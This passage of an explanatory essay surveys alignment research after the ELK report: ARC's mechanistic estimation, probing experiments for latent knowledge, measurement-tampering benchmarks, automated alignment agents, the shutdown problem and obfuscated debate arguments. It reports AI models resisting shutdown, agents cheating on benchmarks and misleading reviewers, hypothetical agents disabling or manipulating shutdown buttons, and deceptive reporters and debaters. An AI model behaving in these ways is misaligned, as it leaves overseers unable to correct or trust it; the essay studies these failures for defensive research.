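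The plan also had practical problems. ARC wanted to build the explanation during the model's training, starting with the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. If a company only wanted to adjust a model it had trained in 2024, ARC might have to ask it to retrain the model from scratch.

Many of his objections are that the goal is extremely ambitious and nobody knows how to reach it, which isn't a counterexample. He compared the work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another laid a road in New York. He gave the ambitious plan about a 0% chance. He explained that with so much at stake, he would have argued himself back into working at ARC if he had put the chance any higher, so the number is hard to use as a forecast.

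The objections partly changed the view of the ARC researcher who replied to him. The researcher had first hoped to postpone empirical regularities and work on a general theory of explanations. After talking to others, he agreed that no realistic use of the theory in alignment could avoid them, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. He still preferred to develop the theory first, but thought ARC should work on both problems in parallel to some extent.

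### Competing with sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more definite goal. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which developers have a program that classifies a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. They want to train the model until catastrophes are extremely unlikely, so they need to know how likely a catastrophe is. They could run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophes, but one that happens once in 10<sup>18</sup> runs would almost certainly never appear.

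Knowledge of the model's structure could help. Perhaps an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds once in a million runs. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>−18</sup>.

Measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million runs instead of 10<sup>18</sup>. But the answer depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, as they might in a model that was planning something, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate that assumes independence. The method therefore needs a real explanation of how the conditions are related.

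ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from the structure of a computation and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Michael Winer gives an example in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, posted no later than 25 May 2026 and still ARC's newest post on 28 September. He considers estimating what fraction of the numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup>, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose somebody checks 100 of them and 60 do. Sampling would suggest 60%. A mechanistic estimator starts from the heuristic argument that even and odd counts are equally likely and that different numbers are unrelated. The 100 results change its answer only for those 100 numbers, so its overall estimate stays within about a millionth of a percentage point of 50%.

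Sampling gives misleading results if a model behaves well on every test and badly elsewhere. A mechanistic estimator doesn't rate a model as safe on good test results alone. It needs an explanation of why the model is safe, and until it has one, it won't identify even a safe model as safe.

ARC conjectures that, for every kind of network, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling in the same computing time if it has a suitable explanation of the network. ARC revised the wording of this "matching sampling principle" through a round of the builder–breaker game. In the first version, the explanation only had to help estimate one number, such as the network's average output, so it could just state that number. The repaired version requires good estimates on random questions from a large set, because a short explanation can't list all the answers.

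ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it can now compare an estimator's error with that of sampling. With ELK, people had to judge a proposal by whether they found the counterexample plausible. By the end of 2025, ARC believed it had matched sampling on networks with random weights. It had supporting experiments and a proof it was still checking. It also had partial results for two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. In 2026, ARC announced the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

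A random network hasn't learned anything, so it can't be deceptive. ARC had earlier worked on estimating the probability of rare outputs. Methods that used the model's internals beat naive sampling, according to the summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. The team then moved to simpler models. This may well be the right order of work, but it postpones the main question, because an explanation matters most when training has put some structure into the weights. Winer wrote that ARC didn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem about describing such structure and using it to improve an estimate.

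### What ARC now says to Matolcsi

In 2026, a researcher who had just returned to ARC answered Matolcsi's posts at length. ARC no longer wants the algorithm to choose what deserves an explanation. A network with a trillion parameters would get one explanation, about as large as the network, covering all the structure it had learned. The estimator would handle the remaining detail by spending more time on each question.

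This also changes which facts the algorithm can accept without explanation. ARC used to think that "a queen is worth nine pawns" might be one of them. Now it wants to explain everything that happens inside a defined computation. For a chess program, that would include predicting how much losing its queen lowers its win rate, and doing so more accurately than playing out a batch of games would. The algorithm can accept unexplained facts only about the outside world, and simpler ones are preferred. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself.

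Winer gives another reason for treating the world and the model differently. Training has shaped the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nature was not shaped this way. He therefore thinks sampling is a safe way to learn how often people ask for homework help, but an unsafe way to learn how the model will respond.

These answers deal with the apples and the Moon fairly well, because the explanation only has to cover what the network learned. They are weaker on models that use the internet or learn from people, where ARC still has to decide which facts about the world to include. The researcher also concedes that the method can't guarantee that an AI built by another AI will be aligned. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

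### Why the direction changed

Mechanistic anomaly detection, the plan that grew most directly out of ELK, is now an optional part of the programme. Winer couldn't say how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could, although many of his colleagues remained optimistic. The plan was "mostly on the back burner" while ARC studied why models perform well. ARC seems to have put it aside because nobody could state it precisely, rather than because somebody had broken it.

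ARC says it changed its goal in 2025 because the new one was more concrete and closer to practical use, and gave researchers a way to judge whether a method was good enough. Winer adds that the work divides easily among academics, who can each take a type of network they know well. Matolcsi says that part of the earlier shift towards small, fully defined tasks was largely a way to avoid empirical regularities for a while.

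The ELK counterexamples still limit what ARC can propose. In the contest, ARC argued that a human simulator could be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could tell what it was doing. Winer applies the same cryptographic idea to whole models and concludes that analysing a finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it appears. This approach is also meant to handle harmful plans based on science that people don't know, because the estimator would get each new fact when the model learned it. Such plans defeated the ELK strategy of having people study the world with AI assistants.

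The counterexamples help to explain why ARC wants explanations built during training, but not why it chose to compete with sampling. Winer's overview doesn't connect either decision to the ELK contest, and similar ideas about scrambled programs were already common in cryptography. ARC might have reached the same plan without publishing a catalogue.

The original ELK problem also remains. *Competing with sampling* notes that a model smarter than the program looking for catastrophes could fool it, much as the vault's AI could fool the person watching the video. ARC defers most of this problem and focuses on estimating the chance that the program reports a catastrophe. Even an excellent estimate would miss a theft that the program couldn't recognise.

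*Heuristic explanations*, an entry in the Shallow Review survey of AI safety research, still lists ARC's work as aimed at the worst case, and ARC's conjecture covers every possible setting of a network's weights. But ARC's successes so far are mostly results about averages over random weights. ARC has therefore kept the worst-case standard for its eventual goal while relaxing it in much of its daily work. It hasn't announced a fundamental obstruction, which was Xu's main condition in 2022 for relaxing the problem.

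It is also easier to tell when the new programme is failing. Winer wants good toy examples of how to describe a network's structure, and says that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

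## Experiments on trained models that took up the ELK problem, 2022–2026

ARC stayed mostly with theory, but other researchers soon built reporters for real language models and measured how often the reporters' answers were true. Scoring a reporter requires knowing the right answers, but the ELK problem is about questions that people can't answer. Experimenters therefore choose questions they can answer and withhold the answers from training. They then have to argue that the results carry over to questions that people can't answer.

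### Consistency without labels

If labels reward a reporter for imitating people, one response is to train without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, gives the two versions probabilities *p*<sub>yes</sub> and *p*<sub>no</sub> of being true. Training minimises

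(*p*<sub>yes</sub> + *p*<sub>no</sub> − 1)² + min(*p*<sub>yes</sub>, *p*<sub>no</sub>)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2% accuracy. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so CCS missed much of the information in the activations.

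Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seemed to contain information about the correct answers that its outputs didn't reflect. However, a footnote reports that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the model's accuracy may have fallen because the extra text was unfamiliar.

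These papers cite the ELK report but study the problem through experiments on current models, whereas ARC had treated it as worst-case theory. The report had already considered penalizing inconsistent answers, and its breaker had responded with a counterexample in which the reporter plays the "look consistent game". Taking that counterexample seriously would have meant asking what else in a language model is as consistent as the truth.

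### Alice's opinion

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof that a probe for almost any feature can minimize the loss used in contrast-consistent search (CCS). The proof divides the questions into two arbitrary groups. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 in the first group, and the reverse in the second, both terms of the loss are zero for every question.

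Like an ELK counterexample, the proof shows that a bad probe could fit perfectly, but not that training would find one. So the group, which included Rohin Shah, tested this on film reviews that a probe should sort into positive and negative. They randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word. In a second experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everybody copies and included a randomly chosen opinion from her. The probes predicted Alice's opinion well but the review's sentiment badly.

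Their third experiment comes closer to the ELK problem. A model has to choose the topic of a short text. In the worked examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answers correctly unless the text is about a company, which she always gets wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Alice's answer therefore differs from the truth only on texts about companies.

Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values. Almost half gave Alice's answer about companies, which is close to the even chance described in the essay on Astral Codex Ten. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the true topic, so the result depends on the method as well as the model.

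This is the best-known evidence that something like a human simulator appears in practice, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that they don't know whether their probes track Alice's beliefs. In the film-review experiment, a probe could do as well by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. That explanation doesn't fit the company experiment, where Alice gives no opinion on the text in question, but the probe there might still be tracking something other than her beliefs.

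They expect better methods to have the same problem. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs is roughly consistent.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a repair to CCS. CCS is meant to remove the obvious difference between prompts that end in "Yes" and prompts that end in "No", but the next most prominent feature may still not be knowledge. The repair sorts the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, so that a feature like the word "Banana" or "Shed" no longer stands out. This helps with features that form clear clusters, so a breaker would look for a feature that doesn't.

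### Easy questions as training data

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested a version of ARC's first strategy, which trains the reporter only on easy questions. They trained eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. For example, when the prompt for an addition problem names Bob, the model accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 34 + 25 = 69.

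The hardest test trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and used them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. There the model's own answers are unreliable, and the questions are harder than any the probe has seen. Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, a measure called AUROC, on which guessing gets 0.5. A probe trained to give Bob's answers scored about 0.53, and one trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts scored about 0.87. The best probe trained only on easy questions scored 0.79, so it recovered roughly

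(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 76%

of the difference (75% before rounding the scores). Probes trained on Alice's questions of every difficulty recovered 89% when tested on Bob's. The share recovered on the hardest test rose with the capability of the original model.

ARC had rejected this strategy in its first round, but here it worked fairly well and beat CCS, which trains without labels. CCS recovered 54% when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they trained it on all the prompts, including Bob's, as its inventors had intended.

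Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth in Bob's prompts, but probes on later layers sometimes reproduced his mistakes. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer. The ELK report's penalty on reading variables that the predictor computes late rests on much the same intuition, but Mallen and colleagues justify their rule with results from their own and other researchers' experiments.

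They also tried a simple anomaly detector. They recorded how probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case was from that pattern. The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It did worse on datasets where the model had barely learned Bob's mistakes, which suggests that it was detecting more than his name.

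The experiment leaves out the case that worried ARC most. A quirky model answers truthfully in one kind of prompt and falsely in another, so a probe trained on Alice's answers learns from examples where the model is truthful. In an appendix, Mallen and colleagues describe a different kind of model, which they leave to future work. It always uses a mechanism that doesn't track the truth, but this shows only on questions people can't check. A recovery rate of 75% is encouraging for easy-to-hard generalization, but it is little evidence of how well a probe would work on a human simulator, which is a model of this second kind.

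### A vault written in Python

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) reproduced the tie from ARC's first round in their data. Their group, Redwood Research, turned the ELK report's diamond vault into thousands of short computer programs. Each program begins with a list that contains a diamond. Code representing a protector and a robber then changes the list, and three measurements follow: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. Other code has already rigged the shine reading and the printed description, so all three measurements come out positive.

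Like ARC's predictor, a first model learns to predict the measurements. The task is then to turn this model into a classifier that detects whether the diamond is really there. The training data have two parts.

- 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always match the truth.
- 20,000 untrusted programs. In 40% the measurements are all positive and the diamond is there, and in 10% they are all positive and it is gone. The rest have at least one negative measurement.

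One in five of the untrusted programs that pass every check has no diamond, and the training data don't show which ones. On the trusted programs, the rules "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements will be positive" fit the labels equally well. Roger and colleagues warn that a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning may learn the second rule.

They also built three other datasets. One consists of stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit and may forge a bank's website instead. On most of the four datasets, their techniques beat simple baselines but didn't reach the maximum score.

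Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering themselves, using 29 templates for easy actions and 76 for hard ones. No program exploits physics that people haven't discovered, so the dataset can't reproduce the later ELK counterexamples. But a builder can now score a new strategy on the same programs as everybody else, whereas on paper the builder and the breaker could only argue about which rule training would prefer.

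### Weaker teachers and coherent answers

Another way to study mistaken supervision is to use a weak model in place of the human supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) helped to establish this design, in which a strong student model learns from a weaker teacher's labels and the experimenter can check whether it copies the teacher's errors. If the teacher gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, a student that imitates it perfectly gets the same 200 wrong. A student that reports what it knows would disagree with the labels on those 200, and training would penalise it each time.

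*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses the design mathematically. In one setting and under certain assumptions, the strong student model beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. The analysis also implies that training for too long makes the student overfit the teacher's labels. Experiments with language models supported the theory. ARC had already suggested stopping training early.

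More recent work has returned to training without labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model generates its own labels for a set of questions, and an algorithm resolves any contradictions. The algorithm then splits the questions into parts, trains the model on all but one part, relabels the remaining part, and repeats. It tends to keep labels that the model can predict from the others. On small training sets, models fine-tuned on these labels have performed as well as models fine-tuned on correct ones.

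*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains this success by treating coherence as a regularizer. A set of answers is coherent if the original model assigns a high probability to their occurring together. Such a set has a short description given what the model has already learned, so a preference for coherence is a kind of complexity penalty.

ARC's counterexample to complexity penalties was a world in which the bad reporter is simpler than the good one. The same could happen here. Suppose the model assigns a joint probability of 2<sup>−60</sup> to the true answers to some questions, and 2<sup>−40</sup> to the answers most people would give. The true answers then take 60 bits to describe and the popular ones take 40, so the search settles on the popular ones. This is quite plausible for a common misconception, since the model learned from people's writing.

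In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) suspected that the good results came partly from convenient test data, so they built less convenient data in three ways.

- They made something other than truth stand out. In pairs of solutions to maths problems, for example, the prompt stated that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random.
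- They made the training examples unbalanced. A method that had to recognise malicious computer commands might see training data in which 99% or all of the commands were safe.
- They mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether a method would be suitably unsure about the opinions.

The researchers tested unsupervised methods and a probe trained on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. No technique did reliably well on any of the three challenges. When they asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Combining several predictors, or adding easy labelled questions to unsupervised training, helped only partly.

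Easy-to-hard generalization recovered most of the gap in quirky models, but it became unreliable when another feature was more prominent than truth. ARC's counterexample exposed this weakness by describing two rules that agree on the easy cases. It couldn't show how often training would produce the wrong rule, and the experiments suggest that this varies a great deal with the data and the method.

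### What the experiments owe to the ELK report

The studies differ in how much they took from ARC.

| Study | Nearest ELK counterexample | Connection to the ELK report |
|---|---|---|
| Roger and colleagues | Two reporters that fit the trusted data equally well | Turn ARC's vault into a dataset |
| Mallen and colleagues | A reporter that is honest only on easy questions | Extend ARC's approach and cite a contest entry |
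| Burns and colleagues | A reporter that only looks consistent | Cite the problem but set aside the worst case |
| Farquhar and colleagues | The human simulator | Cite the problem, but argue from the CCS loss and from models' ability to play characters |
| Canavan and colleagues | The human simulator | Start from known faults such as flattery and political bias, and from the experiments with Alice |

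The first two draw the most on ARC's work. EleutherAI, the research group where Mallen worked, credits the report by Christiano and colleagues with identifying the problem. ARC's influence on Farquhar's group is harder to trace. Vikrant Varma, one of the group's leading members, had co-written an ELK contest entry in 2022 with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, so he knew the human simulator well. But the group's paper arrives at the danger in a different way and credits other researchers with earlier doubts about CCS.

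CCS appeared a year after the ELK report, and the experiments with Alice a year after that. If the catalogue had worked as its supporters hope, somebody would have tested CCS on another person's beliefs straight away, which might have saved a year. But Mallen and colleagues tried training on easy questions within two years of the report, despite ARC's verdict against it. That counts against the fear that catalogues make researchers give up workable ideas, at least for this strategy.

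*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses ARC's distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator. It proposes training a model to answer as evaluators of varying quality would judge, then, once it is in use, asking it to answer for an ideal evaluator. ARC's objection to training on increasingly careful evaluators also applies to this method, since the model might settle on an evaluator that is still fallible. A fair test would therefore include questions that even the best training evaluator gets wrong but the experimenter can answer correctly.

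### Proposals tested by machine

By 2026, AI agents could play the builder, and measured failures could replace the breaker's story. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that trains language models to reduce problems such as flattery and political bias. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the research behind Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for better ways to train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers.

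In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published the largest study so far, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents work on ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The paper version has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

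Five agents work on each problem in parallel, for up to 48 hours. In every round, an agent reads a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, chooses a method and writes it up before seeing how well it works. A monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trains a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program tests it on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculates the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closes, and the overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring one benchmark.

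For all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers.

Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a direct comparison. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, but they couldn't test it and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would on average be about 8 points too high. Noise of that size can't explain a lead of 65 points on deception, but the chance to revise might explain much of it.

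This research is also relevant to catalogues because the agents share a running list of proposals and their results. When Chen and colleagues removed the list in an experiment on flattery, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the literature survey lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition was run only once, and the two starting figures differ by six points, so the benefit of the list could be due to chance.

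The agents' proposals also narrowed somewhat. On flattery, 98% used the same basic method, which was already prominent in the literature. Chen and colleagues then ran two agents that could submit only ideas another model rated as novel. These agents' benchmark scores were as good or better. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on flattery. The usual methods were good enough to keep raising scores, but relying on them led the agents to miss a better method in at least one case.

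Agents can cheat when the breaker is a measured score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection.

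Chen and colleagues name ELK as an example of a problem that, unlike the ones they studied, is hard to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on such problems, automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Agents working on ELK would need a score, and the obvious one is agreement with people's answers, which a human simulator would maximise. The Python vault could supply a better score, because its designers know where the diamond is, but the agents would still learn to catch only the kinds of tampering that somebody had thought to write down.

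## Two older counterexamples that later proposals set out to answer

Nobody has yet fully answered the hardest ELK counterexamples, but two older counterexamples in alignment research have received detailed answers. One concerns people's ability to switch off an AI, and the other debates between AI systems.

### Paying an AI not to care about its off switch

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it has turned against people. A capable AI could seize the detonator or overpower the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would gain nothing by interfering.

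Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tested this idea in a small mathematical model. The group included Armstrong and Yudkowsky. In the model, an agent takes one action, its programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent takes a second action. The agent always picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is its average score over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. It scores points for its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and for a separate shutdown goal if somebody does. The group wanted an agent with five properties:

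1. It shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or get other people to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A fixed score for shutting down rarely achieves this. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from its normal goal, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the button. It can give up 1 point of its normal score to lower this chance to 10% or raise it to 90%.

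| Score for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Lowers the chance | Raises the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the shutdown score is 2, the agent does best by keeping people away from the button, while at 20 it does best by getting them to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. It leaves the button alone only if the score is close to 10, and the right score changes whenever the agent's prospects change.

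Utility indifference recalculates the payoff for every action. If somebody presses the button, the agent gets its shutdown score plus a correction:

expected normal score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody does.

Suppose an agent expects 10 points from its normal goal and 2 from shutting down. A correction adds 8 points to the shutdown score, so the agent expects 10 whether or not somebody presses the shutdown button. If it loses a point by tampering with the button, it expects 9 in either case. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and that it won't give up any of its normal score just to change the chance of a press.

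Then they looked for ways to break it. Suppose the agent writes software to control the heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery respond to the shutdown button would lower the agent's normal score from 10 points to 9.99. If the machinery ignores the button, the agent's shutdown score falls by 1,000 points, but the correction rises to make up for the loss. The agent therefore writes software that ignores the button, and it would do so for any gain in normal score, however small, no matter how much harm resulted.

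The agent may also "manage the news". Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal score if nobody presses it is 10. The correction gives the agent 10 points after tails too, so it builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its own button might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people shut it down.

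Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of calculating expectations might stop the agent from managing the news. The problem with the machinery looked harder to fix, because compensating the agent for losses at shutdown is central to the method. They suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

### Preferences that don't compare long runs with short ones

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, proposed a solution in a 2023 entry for another prize contest, the AI Alignment Awards. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. These requirements cover four of the five properties from *Corrigibility* and leave out the one about building other agents, which utility indifference had failed to provide.

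Thornley proved three theorems showing that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. Thorstad (2026) restates one of them in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Roughly, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will press it. These are the agents with shutdown scores of 2 and 20 in the example above.

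The theorems are useful to a builder because a new proposal could drop any of their conditions. Some assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Roughly, this means that if an agent has no preference between two outcomes, even the smallest improvement to one of them creates a preference. Utility indifference keeps this assumption and aims to give the two outcomes exactly equal utility. But people's preferences often aren't complete. Someone who can't choose between a career in law and one in music probably still can't after the law firm offers another $100 a year.

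Thornley wants an agent to have gaps like this between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is everything that happens up to the agent's shutdown. The agent can prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but never to one of a different length.

Suppose an agent makes 4 units of something if people shut it down early and 10 if they don't, and each is equally likely. By spending 1 unit, it can lower the chance of an early shutdown to 10%. It then makes 3 units in a short run or 9 in a long one. An ordinary agent compares the averages:

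leave the button alone: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7

interfere: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4.

It therefore interferes. Thornley's agent compares 4 with 3 for short runs and 10 with 9 for long ones. Interfering is worse in both cases, so the agent leaves the button alone. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves that preferences of this kind, together with other conditions, imply a more general rule for choosing under uncertainty.

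To train such an agent, Thornley proposed giving it less reward when it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. As a simplified example, suppose the agent earns 1 point for each task, and the reward for a length falls by 10% each time the agent repeats it. Ten long runs earn about 6.5 points, while five long and five short ones earn about 8.2. Training therefore favours an agent that varies the length at random but still does well at each length.

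Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried this method on agents trained by reinforcement learning and on two language models, Qwen and Llama. They then tested the language models on a kind of choice that the training hadn't included, in which a model could pay to influence when it was shut down. The training lowered the average probability of paying from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Before the training, paying was the most likely choice on more than half the prompts, and afterwards on almost none. A model with a 30% chance of interfering would be unreliable in an emergency, but the result is some evidence that the learned behaviour carries over to new situations.

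### Objections to Thornley's proposal

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that incomplete preferences make agents follow dominated strategies, which are worse than some other available strategy. For example, an agent might swap a good long run for a short one, since it has no preference between them, and then swap the short one for a worse long run. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) offers theorems to show that agents with incomplete preferences needn't follow dominated strategies. An agent could remember the good long run and refuse the second swap.

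The property that Thornley left out also came up as an objection. A critic commenting on his 2024 post about the proposal argued that an AI that wanted paperclips would still prefer to build a successor, and doubted that training could produce the preferences Thornley wants. Thornley answers the worry about successors by saying that the AI would have trouble aligning them with its own goals and wouldn't give up anything to build them in secret, so people would probably notice. He makes a similar point about managing the news. This is a reasonable answer if secrecy requires giving something up, but a breaker could describe a world in which the easiest successor to build is one that people can't see.

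Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" by making models perform worse. Cullen and colleagues' reinforcement-learning agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than ordinary agents, depending on the training algorithm, which seems to contradict this. But their usefulness score measures how well an agent does at each length of run and leaves out what a user loses when the agent picks a short run at random.

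Thorstad also doubts that current evidence shows a serious danger. He discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved maths problems and were told partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown 88–95% of the time. The firmest instruction to allow shutdown lowered the rate to 2% for Grok 4, the most resistant model. When researchers at DeepMind told three leading models how to shut themselves down, the models stopped resisting. Clear instructions may therefore be enough for models like these, but *Corrigibility* is about agents whose goals give them a reason to ignore instructions.

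In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson return to an option that Soares and colleagues had rejected. They propose building an AI that *wants* to shut down, like the agent with a shutdown score of 20. If such an AI learned to escape human control, they argue, it would use its freedom to switch itself off. They discuss the objection from *Corrigibility* that it might manipulate people into pressing the button, but don't think the problem is so serious.

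### A flaw that neither debater can find

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a person decides which one wins without having to follow the whole argument. Suppose one AI has written a large change to a program and the other claims that a function in it gives the wrong result. The first defends the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step. Eventually they may disagree only about which version of a software library the company uses, which a person can look up.

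If each claim in a debate splits into two smaller ones, 20 rounds are enough to reach a single step in an argument of about a million steps. Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge with limited computing power could use such debates to settle problems far too complex for it to solve alone. But the proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the flaw in a dishonest argument.

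Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, described experiments with human judges and debaters on physics problems. Judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they would be careful but still find the debate problems hard. The experiments resembled the builder–breaker game with real players. When dishonest debaters steered the discussion away from their weak points, the researchers made both sides set out explicit claims and then continue from one of them. Dishonest debaters also used ambiguous words and chose a meaning later, so the researchers let the opponent question a teammate who hadn't seen the later part of the debate. Barnes and Christiano describe ten problems they found ways to deal with and one they couldn't repair, the obfuscated argument.

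An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion that contains very few mistakes. Both debaters know that it must be wrong somewhere, but neither knows where. The post includes a recipe for building one from simple logic. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both of these:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

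Exactly one of the two claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater then keeps splitting each claim in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false. An opponent who picks a claim at random finds the false one about 0.1% of the time.

A judge can't distrust all long arguments, because honest ones may also have many steps that all need to be right. Whether or not the argument is honest, the judge sees one debater who trusts it and another who insists that it contains a mistake but can't say where.

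Barnes and Christiano also give an example that uses a very large number known not to be prime. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no factors below some point and none above it. To show which claim is false, the opponent would have to find a factor, which may take far too much computation. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably see through this trick, because an honest debater can prove much more simply that the number isn't prime. They couldn't find a similar difference between honest and obfuscated arguments in the physics problems they had studied.

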